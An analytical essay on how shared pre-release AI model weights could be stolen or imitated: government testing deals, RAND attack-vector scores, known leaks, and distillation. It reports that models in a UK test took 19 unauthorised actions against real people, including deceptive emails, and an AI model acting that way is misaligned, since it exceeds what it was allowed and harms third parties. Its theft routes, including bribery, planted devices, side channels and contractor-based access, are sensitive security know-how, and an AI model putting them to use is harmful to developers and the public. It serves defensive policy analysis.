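# Protecting Shared Pre-Release AI Models from Theft and Unlimited Elicitation

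## What developers share before release, and in what form

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually let some outsiders use a new model before the public can. Some are government testers, who want to know whether the model could help someone break into computer systems or build a weapon. Others run important software and want to fix its flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Testers often ask for a version with reduced safeguards, because they learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. These safeguards, which are meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks, include trained refusals, filters, user monitoring and account bans.

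So a developer may share its strongest system, sometimes with protections off, with people it does not employ. The risk depends heavily on whether those people can only use the model or have a copy of it. Public announcements tend to be vague about this.

### The file and the account

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer starts with random numbers and adjusts them over weeks or months of training on enormous amounts of text, until the calculation that uses them produces useful answers. The program that carries out the calculation is short by comparison, and competent engineers elsewhere could write something similar, so most of what the developer paid for is in the weights. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint.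 A checkpoint can be anything from an early, half-trained model to the version that goes on sale the following week.

A leading model might plausibly have 1.8 trillion weights, though developers mostly keep the real figures secret. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, its file would be 3.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder because the chips normally need to hold all the weights in memory at once. At 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, a common size, that takes at least 45 AI chips, not counting the memory needed for the computation itself. Few hobbyists have that many, but a company, a national laboratory or a foreign intelligence service has them or can rent them.

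Most users have an account with the developer but no access to the file itself. Their text goes to servers the developer controls, the model produces an answer there, and only the answer comes back. The developer can log each request, cap the number of requests, put filters around the model and close the account.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic then suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. It could do this because customers used the models through accounts. If a customer had held the weights, Anthropic could only have asked it to stop using them.

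Anyone with the model's weights file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer seeing any of the requests. They can also copy the file or train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), which can change how it behaves. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights on rented machines, notes that a competitor with a stolen file can reuse it, fine-tune it or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. Accounts can be misused too, as the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed, but a developer that notices can switch the account off.

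Early access can involve only a login, or it can involve a shared copy, which is riskier. A shared copy is a checkpoint that runs on, or has moved to, systems outside the developer's sole control. Its holder is the government body, cloud company or partner that keeps it.

### Government testers in the United States and Britain

Formal early access for the US government began in 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration later turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on national security.

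On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of participating developers to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also states that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards" and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, so people outside CAISI may also have access to a model.

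A developer can "provide" a model without handing over its weights, for example by switching off its filters for one customer's account. It is unclear from the announcement whether developers transfer the weights or only give this kind of access, and the answer may well differ between companies and between tests.

CAISI might also not be able to do much with a file. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the centre lacks the big companies' staff and computing power for rigorous testing, though Ji thought the new partnerships might help. If CAISI is short of engineers, it is presumably also short of people to guard the file, although this would matter less if another agency kept the file in a classified facility.

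Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also had early access, under a looser arrangement. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release to the public because of its hacking ability. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July the institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access on and key cyber-safety classifiers (automatic filters for hacking requests) off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The episode confirms that a government body outside the United States has run very strong models with some of the safeguards off, though it is mainly about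 containing a model during a test. Again, nothing in the report implies that the weights had left the developers.

The British arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute a pre-release test, and had not publicly explained why when The Next Web published *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By contrast, RUSI notes that the EU's AI Act empowers the EU AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them.

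### Partners: Project Glasswing and its relatives

Private organisations also get early access. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing around the original Mythos model so that approved organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It gave Mythos 5.1 only to Glasswing partners. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cyber model.

Until the summer of 2026, the companies picked these partners themselves. In July, CNBC reported that the lists would need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases and that participation is voluntary. OpenAI's experience in June suggests that voluntary participation can be hard to distinguish from government approval. The Center for American Progress'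 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it was starting GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were.

All of these reports describe access to a model, but none describes a partner receiving the weights. Partners probably get accounts, because a defender who wants to scan its own code has no obvious need for the weights, and Anthropic has good reason to keep them.

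### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order that now frames all this in the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". The same departments had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

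- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, who get it before the public, though most press reports count them back from public release. The government therefore sees the model first, when hardly anyone outside the company has used it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that an earlier draft would have had developers share their models at least 90 days before public release.

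Section 3 makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements of four kinds. Confidentiality covers who may learn about the model and its test results, cybersecurity covers break-ins by outsiders, insider risk covers abuse by people with legitimate access, and intellectual-property protection covers the developer's commercial interest in its work. The same clause adds terms on use and nondisclosure. These requirements are sensible, and they suit access through a login about as well as a transfer of the model's weights. But the order sets no minimum standard for any of the four, and it uses the single word "access" for every form of sharing. RUSI complained that the arrangement comes "without any public account of what that access actually involves".

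Under Section 3, the order also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that licensing has emerged anyway, because the government forced Anthropic's models off the market ten days after the order and OpenAI then complied with a request to limit its own launch. Whether or not this counts as licensing, a company that finds it hard to refuse access will also find it hard to insist on where the copy is kept and who guards it. RUSI points out that without a shared standard, each company negotiates those terms alone.

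### The unpublished framework

The framework contains details that could settle what developers share before release and in what form, but the administration has withheld it. Officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others at the White House on 4 August 2026, and news emerged the same day that they did not plan to publish it. Only a few of its terms have leaked. *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that neither criterion is clearly defined. During the 30-day review, the models would be "stored in high-security environments", with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

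"Stored" is the strongest public hint that weights may move, because the word wouldn't normally describe access through an account. The high-security environment could be a government facility or a locked-down part of the developer's own data centre. Nolan reads the line about employees as a restriction on the developer's staff, which would fit a freeze on the developer's own systems rather well. The leaked wording would also fit a rule that keeps company staff away from a government copy, or limits on officials.

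Under another of the leaked terms, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints. This makes sense for testing, since results from a half-trained model are weak evidence about the product. It also means that anyone who stole a copy shared under the framework would have nearly the finished product.

Later news has added little. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework's text was still unreleased. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A separate accord between the administration and six companies produced dated commitments on 3 December. CNA's *US administration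 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an external auditor for model safety, a board committee to review compliance, and internal controls on what models do, but nothing on model copies held by the government.

### Where weights have demonstrably moved

The clearest documented transfer went to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 the laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on Venado, its latest supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* added that Microsoft would help and that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the system. Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported in Vox that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with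 armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the model o3 (quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by late August o3 was running on Venado, which had meanwhile moved to a classified network.

This shows that a leading developer will hand its weights to a government under some conditions, but it is weaker evidence about pre-release sharing. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so the model's abilities were already public and only the file in the briefcases was still secret. OpenAI shared it for weapons-related and other scientific research, not for a safety test. The laboratory is also an unusual recipient, with decades of practice at guarding secrets and a machine of 2,560 AI superchips, far more than the 45 chips in the example above. Its announcement does not cover what control, if any, OpenAI kept over the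 file after delivery.

Elsewhere the evidence is more indirect. The Pentagon offers custom versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its three million staff through a platform called GenAI.mil, but TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* does not say where the weights are stored. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence work. Weights could be stored there, but no transfer has been documented so far.

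Classified networks do not connect directly to the public internet, so an official working on one can't log in to a developer's ordinary service. A model used there almost certainly runs from weights stored on the classified side, whether the machines belong to an agency or to a cloud company with a classified region. If CAISI uses the provision for classified testing in its agreements, the developer will therefore probably share a copy of the model. There is no public information on whether CAISI has used the provision with an unreleased model.

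Sharing models through commercial clouds is routine but gets much less attention. Developers rent a large part of their computing, so weights often sit on hardware that another company owns and maintains. Anthropic, for example, has deals with Amazon's cloud business and with Google. *CloakLM* explains that this exposure is hard to avoid because answering users means spreading the model across rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, and the same checkpoint stays in place for millions of requests. A developer that tests an unreleased model on rented machines has presumably already shared a copy before any government asks for one.

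### Why a government might want its own copy

A login is much safer for everyone, but the best reason for a government to want the model file is probably to keep its test questions secret. The benchmark under Section 3 is classified, and a question about a particular weapon or an unrepaired flaw in a particular system can reveal what the government knows. Questions that testers send to a developer's servers may end up in its logs. If they later leak into training data, the benchmark is also spoiled, because the next model will have been trained on the answers. OpenAI makes a related argument in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, where it says the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing environments that no private company can replicate.

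Some tests also need the model's weights, because an ordinary account doesn't let an evaluator read the model's internal activity while it works, or fine-tune it to find out whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. But the developer can run such tests on the evaluator's behalf, or open up more of the system, without sending the weights anywhere. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that the British institute wrote in 2025 of "deep system access" provided by developers, which seems to mean intermediate access of this kind.

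Having its own copy of the model also makes a tester more independent of the developer. A developer that hosts the test can watch it and alter the model from one day to the next. It can also withdraw, as the British saw with Mythos 5.1. The Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A department with its own copy could keep the model running without the vendor's continuing cooperation, which would be convenient for the department but is what a developer in Anthropic's position would fear.

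A government may also want to use the model. Semafor's columnist argued in August that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on upcoming models, which would be valuable for both offensive and defensive hacking. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, quotes Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who expects the government to use the model for defence during the 30 days while evaluators are still testing it. Bearman would like a longer window, because outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

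A developer that shares a model through an account can end the access window on day 30 by revoking the password. If it shares the weights as a file, the holder has to delete them and every backup, and the developer mostly has to take the holder's word that this happened.

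## How a shared copy can be stolen or imitated

Once a holder has the weights, a thief can steal them without getting past the developer's security. The thief could break into the holder's network, bribe one of its administrators, or find a backup disk that nobody wiped. Someone with only accounts that can query the model can still collect its answers and train another model on them.

The fullest public treatment of weight theft is probably RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which came out in 2024. RAND is an American research organisation that does a lot of national security work. It lists 38 "attack vectors", meaning techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, and estimates how well five grades of attacker would do with each. The grades run from OC1 to OC5, short for "operational capacity":

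- OC1: one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000
- OC2: one broadly capable professional, several weeks and up to $10,000
- OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or an insider who has much less money and skill but legitimate access
- OC4: 100 people from various trades, including human intelligence and physical operations, with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources
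- OC5: 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of published research, with several years and up to $1 billion

Many foreign intelligence agencies operate at OC4, and RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations of that size a year. OC5 covers only the few operations those countries prioritize most.

RAND (2024) rated the attacks by interviewing 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and condensing their opinions into scores. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%.

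RAND scored these attacks against a hypothetical average tech company with only commonplace security, and counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief towards the weights, even if several more steps remained. So a 5 doesn't mean the thief has an 80% chance of getting the model. But each score covers a single operation, and attackers can try again. If an attack works 10% of the time, which RAND would score as 1, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance that at least one works.

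A classified government network is presumably harder to steal from than an average tech company, so the scores are better for comparing routes than for predicting losses. The experts also disagreed a lot about what the most capable states can do, and much less about criminals and amateurs. Some scores may now be too low, because Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reported in July 2026 that AI models took only hours to carry out an intrusion that would take a talented human a couple of weeks.

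The table has RAND's scores for some of the routes that matter most for a shared copy.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Newly found flaw that the vendor doesn't know about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure extra copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
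| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### Software flaws, logins and extra copies

To break in through software, an attacker needs a flaw that lets them run their own commands on one of the target's machines. Often the vendor has published a fix that the target hasn't installed, so even amateurs score 3 here. Flaws the vendor doesn't know about, called zero-days, take more skill to find. Criminal groups can find individual ones, but RAND thinks only states are likely to have many.

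AI systems also have some flaws of their own. The software that runs a model is complicated and changes quickly, and RAND gives OC3 attackers a 4 for finding weaknesses in it. It also gives them a 4 for "prompt-triggered code execution", where text sent to the model causes the surrounding software to run an attacker's commands.

A holder that runs its own copy needs its own installation of all this software and has to keep it up to date. The developer has engineers who work on the same software every day, but a government agency may have two or three people looking after it alongside other duties. Classified networks could well be slower to update, because staff have to check each update and carry it across from outside. Money is part of the problem, and a developer that cares enough could send its own engineers.

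Attackers can often log in instead of exploiting a flaw. They might trick an employee into giving up a password, or find one that somebody left exposed. They then try to turn an ordinary account into a more powerful one, and RAND gives OC3 attackers a 5 for this step. A shared copy creates new logins for the holder's administrators and testers, and perhaps for the developer's support engineers, which gives attackers more people to trick. It also isn't obvious who is responsible for closing a contractor's account when the contractor leaves halfway through a test.

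RAND also considers attacks on the access control system itself, such as breaking its encryption or planting a secret backdoor in it. No attacker below OC4 scores above 2 on these attacks. Thieves would usually do better to bypass the system, for example by looking for "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", where both grades of state attacker score 5.

This last route matters a lot for sharing because a shared copy is itself an additional copy and tends to lead to more. There may be a disk left over from the delivery, a nightly backup, and a second version that an evaluator made for fine-tuning. Securing the main server doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere. The holder may not have a full list of these copies, and the developer almost certainly doesn't.

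### Government networks under AI-aided attack

Even classified government systems may not be secure enough to remove these worries. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems as part of Project Glasswing. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos identified vulnerabilities within hours, according to a June 2026 story available as KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

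Senator Mark Warner had earlier given a more dramatic account at a Senate hearing on 11 June. He said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. AP's official said that finding the vulnerabilities so quickly did not mean that the model could exploit them in that time. The official's account seems safer to rely on, because finding a flaw is far short of stealing files, and the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

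Even so, this is bad news for a government that wants to host model weights. It seems that these systems had flaws their owners hadn't found or hadn't fixed, and that a model could find them much faster than the owners expected. Other attackers may soon be able to do the same, if they can't already. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in a letter that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing against the restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down how special Mythos is, but many of them also said they regularly use other models for security audits.

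It's unclear how much access Mythos started with. If the testers placed it inside a classified network, we learn little from the exercise about whether an outsider could get in. RAND gives even OC4 attackers only a 2 for reaching an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the outside), though OC5 attackers get a 4. A thief would also have to get several terabytes back out. The exercise raises more concern about theft by someone who already has some access, such as a low-level employee who shouldn't be able to reach the weights but could with a model's help.

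*Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, focuses on old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise. It recommends that organisations first divide up their networks, isolate their most important systems and improve detection while they plan longer upgrades. For a shared model, this probably means a new, separate environment, since part of an old network would inherit that network's flaws. The host could also have a model search the environment for flaws, and fix what it finds, before the weights arrive.

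### Insiders and suppliers

An insider can skip most of the steps above. RAND puts insiders in OC3 along with criminal groups because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences differ. Its example is a senior member of the research team, who has fewer resources than a hacking group but already has access to sensitive systems. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a lot, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

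Outsiders can also try to recruit or plant an insider. RAND scores both bribery and extortion at 4 for OC3 attackers, so organised criminals could plausibly manage either. Getting an agent hired by the target takes more patience and a convincing false history, and RAND thinks it is unlikely to work for anyone below OC4.

When a developer shares its weights, the holder's staff become potential insider threats too. Government employees with security clearances have gone through checks that most tech workers haven't, which should help. But foreign intelligence services already spend much of their effort on recruiting government employees, and may have recruited some of them before the model arrives. The developer also can't interview these people or look at their logs, and may not know their names.

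A copy held abroad may also be a target for the holder's own government. RAND warns that security will be significantly harder for organisations whose national intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Its list of attack vectors also includes "organizationally approved access", for which OC5 attackers score 5. This is a problem for any sharing arrangement, because the holder's access is approved from the start and the developer has to hope that approval isn't extended to others.

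People at the organization holding the copy may also learn how the model works. RAND's 2024 report suggests that someone with the weights might be able to infer the model's architecture (the structure of its calculation). According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Network security would not prevent such leaks, and a competitor would find the insights useful even without the weights.

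Attackers can also get in indirectly through a supplier, by compromising a product or service that the target uses and waiting for the target to install it or connect to it. RAND gives OC3 attackers a 4 for this, whether they go through equipment, outside services or software libraries. Vendors that only hold information about the target are a less promising route, with scores of 2 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, although information from a vendor did help outsiders reach Mythos Preview.

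Each holder has its own suppliers. An agency might rent machines from one company, hire a second to maintain them and a third to write the tests. The developer can put security terms in its contract with the agency, but it has no contract with the maintenance firm. If the developer and the holder use the same supplier, sharing the model adds less risk, because a compromise of that supplier would have exposed the developer anyway.

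### Physical access and side channels

Some attackers would rather attack on site. A cheap way is to plant a small device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer, and scores this kind of attack at 4 for OC3. Direct physical access to the sensitive machines is harder, and scores 3 for both OC3 and OC4. An armed break-in scores 4 only at OC5. A military takeover scores just 2 even for the top states, and would be hard to keep secret.

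A national laboratory is probably better than a commercial data centre at keeping intruders out, so sharing could be fairly harmless for physical security. The exceptions are transporting the model and taking laptops off site. When OpenAI's representative took o3 to Los Alamos in metal briefcases, the whole model was briefly in a few boxes that someone could have stolen. The armed guards therefore make sense, though good encryption would matter more, provided the key travelled separately. RAND gives OC4 attackers a score of 4 for getting at devices away from the main site, such as an administrator's laptop in a hotel room.

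Sending the weights over a network avoids physical transport but exposes the transfer to wiretaps. RAND scores eavesdropping at 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, presumably because states can access telephone exchanges and undersea cables. Encryption is again the obvious defense.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions, which all vary slightly with the data being processed, and can sometimes infer the data from them. The attacker needs the right equipment and usually has to be close to the machine or run software on it. RAND scores these attacks 1 for attackers below OC4 and only 3 for OC5, though they were among the attacks its experts disagreed about most. Reconstructing terabytes of weights this way would be very slow. An encryption key is much smaller, so a sensible attacker would use a side channel to get the key and steal the encrypted file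 another way.

How much the holder adds to this risk depends on who else is nearby. In a shared data centre, other customers may run software on neighbouring machines. A facility for classified work admits fewer outsiders and may have shielding against stray emissions.

### Why every copy counts

Suppose that holder *i* has a probability p_i of losing its copy within a year, and that holders fail independently. Holder *i* then keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p_i. To get the chance that every holder succeeds, multiply these together. The chance of at least one loss is whatever remains:

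1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If five careful holders, perhaps the developer and four others, each have a 2% risk of losing the model, the chance that all five keep it safe is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one loss is 9.6%. Adding a sixth, less careful holder with a 20% risk raises that chance to 27.7%.

These inputs are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate real ones, but the weakest holder dominates the total under a wide range of inputs. Halving the sixth holder's risk to 10% would reduce the total to 18.6%. Halving the risk at all five careful holders would only reduce it to 23.9%, and would probably cost far more because those holders have already made the cheap improvements.

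Deleting the copy early also helps a lot. If the sixth holder keeps the weights for 30 days instead of a year, and its risk is spread evenly over time, that risk falls from 20% to about 1.8% and the total falls to 11.3%. These figures are optimistic, because an attacker who knows when the testing window opens will concentrate on those 30 days, and one who is already inside the network only has to wait for the file to arrive. They also depend on the holder deleting every copy.

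The assumption that the holders' risks are independent is also doubtful, because holders buy the same equipment and run the same software. One newly found flaw could expose several of them at once. If each holder's risk stays the same, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one loss, because losses tend to happen together. That chance can't be lower than 20%, the highest risk of any single holder, or higher than 30%, the sum of all six risks.

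A bigger problem with the formula is that it treats each holder's risk as fixed, when attackers can choose their targets. A state that wants the weights can study all six holders and put its whole effort into the sixth. That might push the sixth holder's risk well above 20%, while making the others somewhat safer because nobody is attacking them. Adding a weak holder could therefore be worse than the formula suggests.

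### What has leaked so far

Two language models have leaked after their developers shared the weights. Meta gave outside researchers access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, and by 8 March the press reported that it had leaked online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed the leak of a model that the press described as close to GPT-4 in performance. The leak came from one of Mistral's early-access customers. RAND cites both leaks and counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time "was irreversibly leaked".

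In both leaks, the developer had chosen to give outsiders a copy, and the copy got out from there without anyone having to break into the developer. This fits the worry about holders quite well, though LLaMA is a weak comparison for a secret government test. Meta had shared it widely for research, presumably with much less security than a developer would now demand for its strongest unreleased model. The Mistral leak is a closer comparison because early-access customers are the kind of partner that today's programmes involve.

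Governments have lost secret digital files too. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, the agency that now decides which models count as covered frontier models. RAND uses the NSA's losses as one of its examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, and also cites the 2017 report that WikiLeaks had obtained a trove of the CIA's hacking tools. The tools were probably far smaller than a modern weights file, so they would have been easier to extract. But they were valuable secrets, and agencies that specialise in guarding secrets still failed to protect them.

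The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that many governments support, reported no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two leaks don't contradict this if "theft" means that an outsider took the file without permission. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved people using a model or copying its answers, not taking its weights. The lack of known thefts is probably only a little reassuring. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they know of never became public, and a developer has little to notice if a thief runs a stolen model quietly.

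The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best-documented failure of a restricted-access programme. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, but a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it on the day of the announcement.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, recounts a story that Bloomberg broke. One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, which gave them some initial access. They then guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies with training. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they guessed the model's web address.

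The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, but it had used the model continuously and still had access when the story came out about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems.

None of this involved stealing weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route. Still, the route resembled those on RAND's list. It combined a contractor's legitimate access, a leak at a different supplier, and a location that seems to have been protected mainly by being hard to guess. The same combination could give someone access to a shared copy if the holder made similar mistakes.

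David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that "it was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The formula for holders supports this. If 3,000 people each had one chance in a thousand of letting an outsider in (again, invented numbers), the chance of at least one failure would be 95%. Lindner also argued that if a random online forum could get access, China already had it. He may be right, but this is speculation. An intelligence service has more skill than a Discord group, but the group had a contractor and a lucky guess, which skill doesn't guarantee.

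### Imitation through answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a form of copying when a competitor does it without permission, and it works even if the weights never leave the developer's servers.

The student's owner first assembles a large number of questions that call for the skill they want, such as writing software. They send these to the teacher and save the answers, perhaps discarding the bad ones. Then they fine-tune the student on the results. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and this training raises the probability that the student gives to the tokens the teacher actually wrote. In symbols, it minimises

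−Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the question, y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the student's probability for that token given everything before it. The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer.

Competitors can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at a task, then train the student further by rewarding the attempts that got high grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes such grading requests from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as well as prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

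In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to a congressional committee, also in February, according to later testimony by Yusuf Mahmood.

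In a June letter to two senators, which Reuters saw and The Standard reported on, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a later, larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, about what a busy but ordinary customer might send. Limits on individual accounts would therefore do little to stop such a campaign, and Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts instead.

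In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies allege that distillation is central to how these companies develop models, and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation.

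According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, based on technical records and in some cases on confirmation from other companies, and the agencies' account is similar. But Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on chips and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to The Next Web. The advisory says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than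 saying Beijing ordered them. It seems likely that large-scale distillation happened, but it's much less clear how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure what the student model learned.

A distilled model usually falls short of the original, for several reasons. Distillation covers only the questions that someone thought to ask the original, so the copy relies on its earlier training for everything else. The copy may also be smaller, with less capacity for what the original learned. Developers often hide their models' full reasoning, and an explanation that a model writes afterwards may differ from how it reached the answer.

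Imitation works especially poorly on long tasks. The teacher's examples mostly show work that is going well, so once the student makes a mistake, it may be in a situation that none of the examples cover. Small differences in reliability also add up. As an illustration, if a task has 100 steps and any error is fatal, a teacher that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90% of its attempts, but a student at 99% finishes only 37%. Hacking into a network is a long task, so a student could do nearly as well as its teacher on short questions and still be a much worse hacker.

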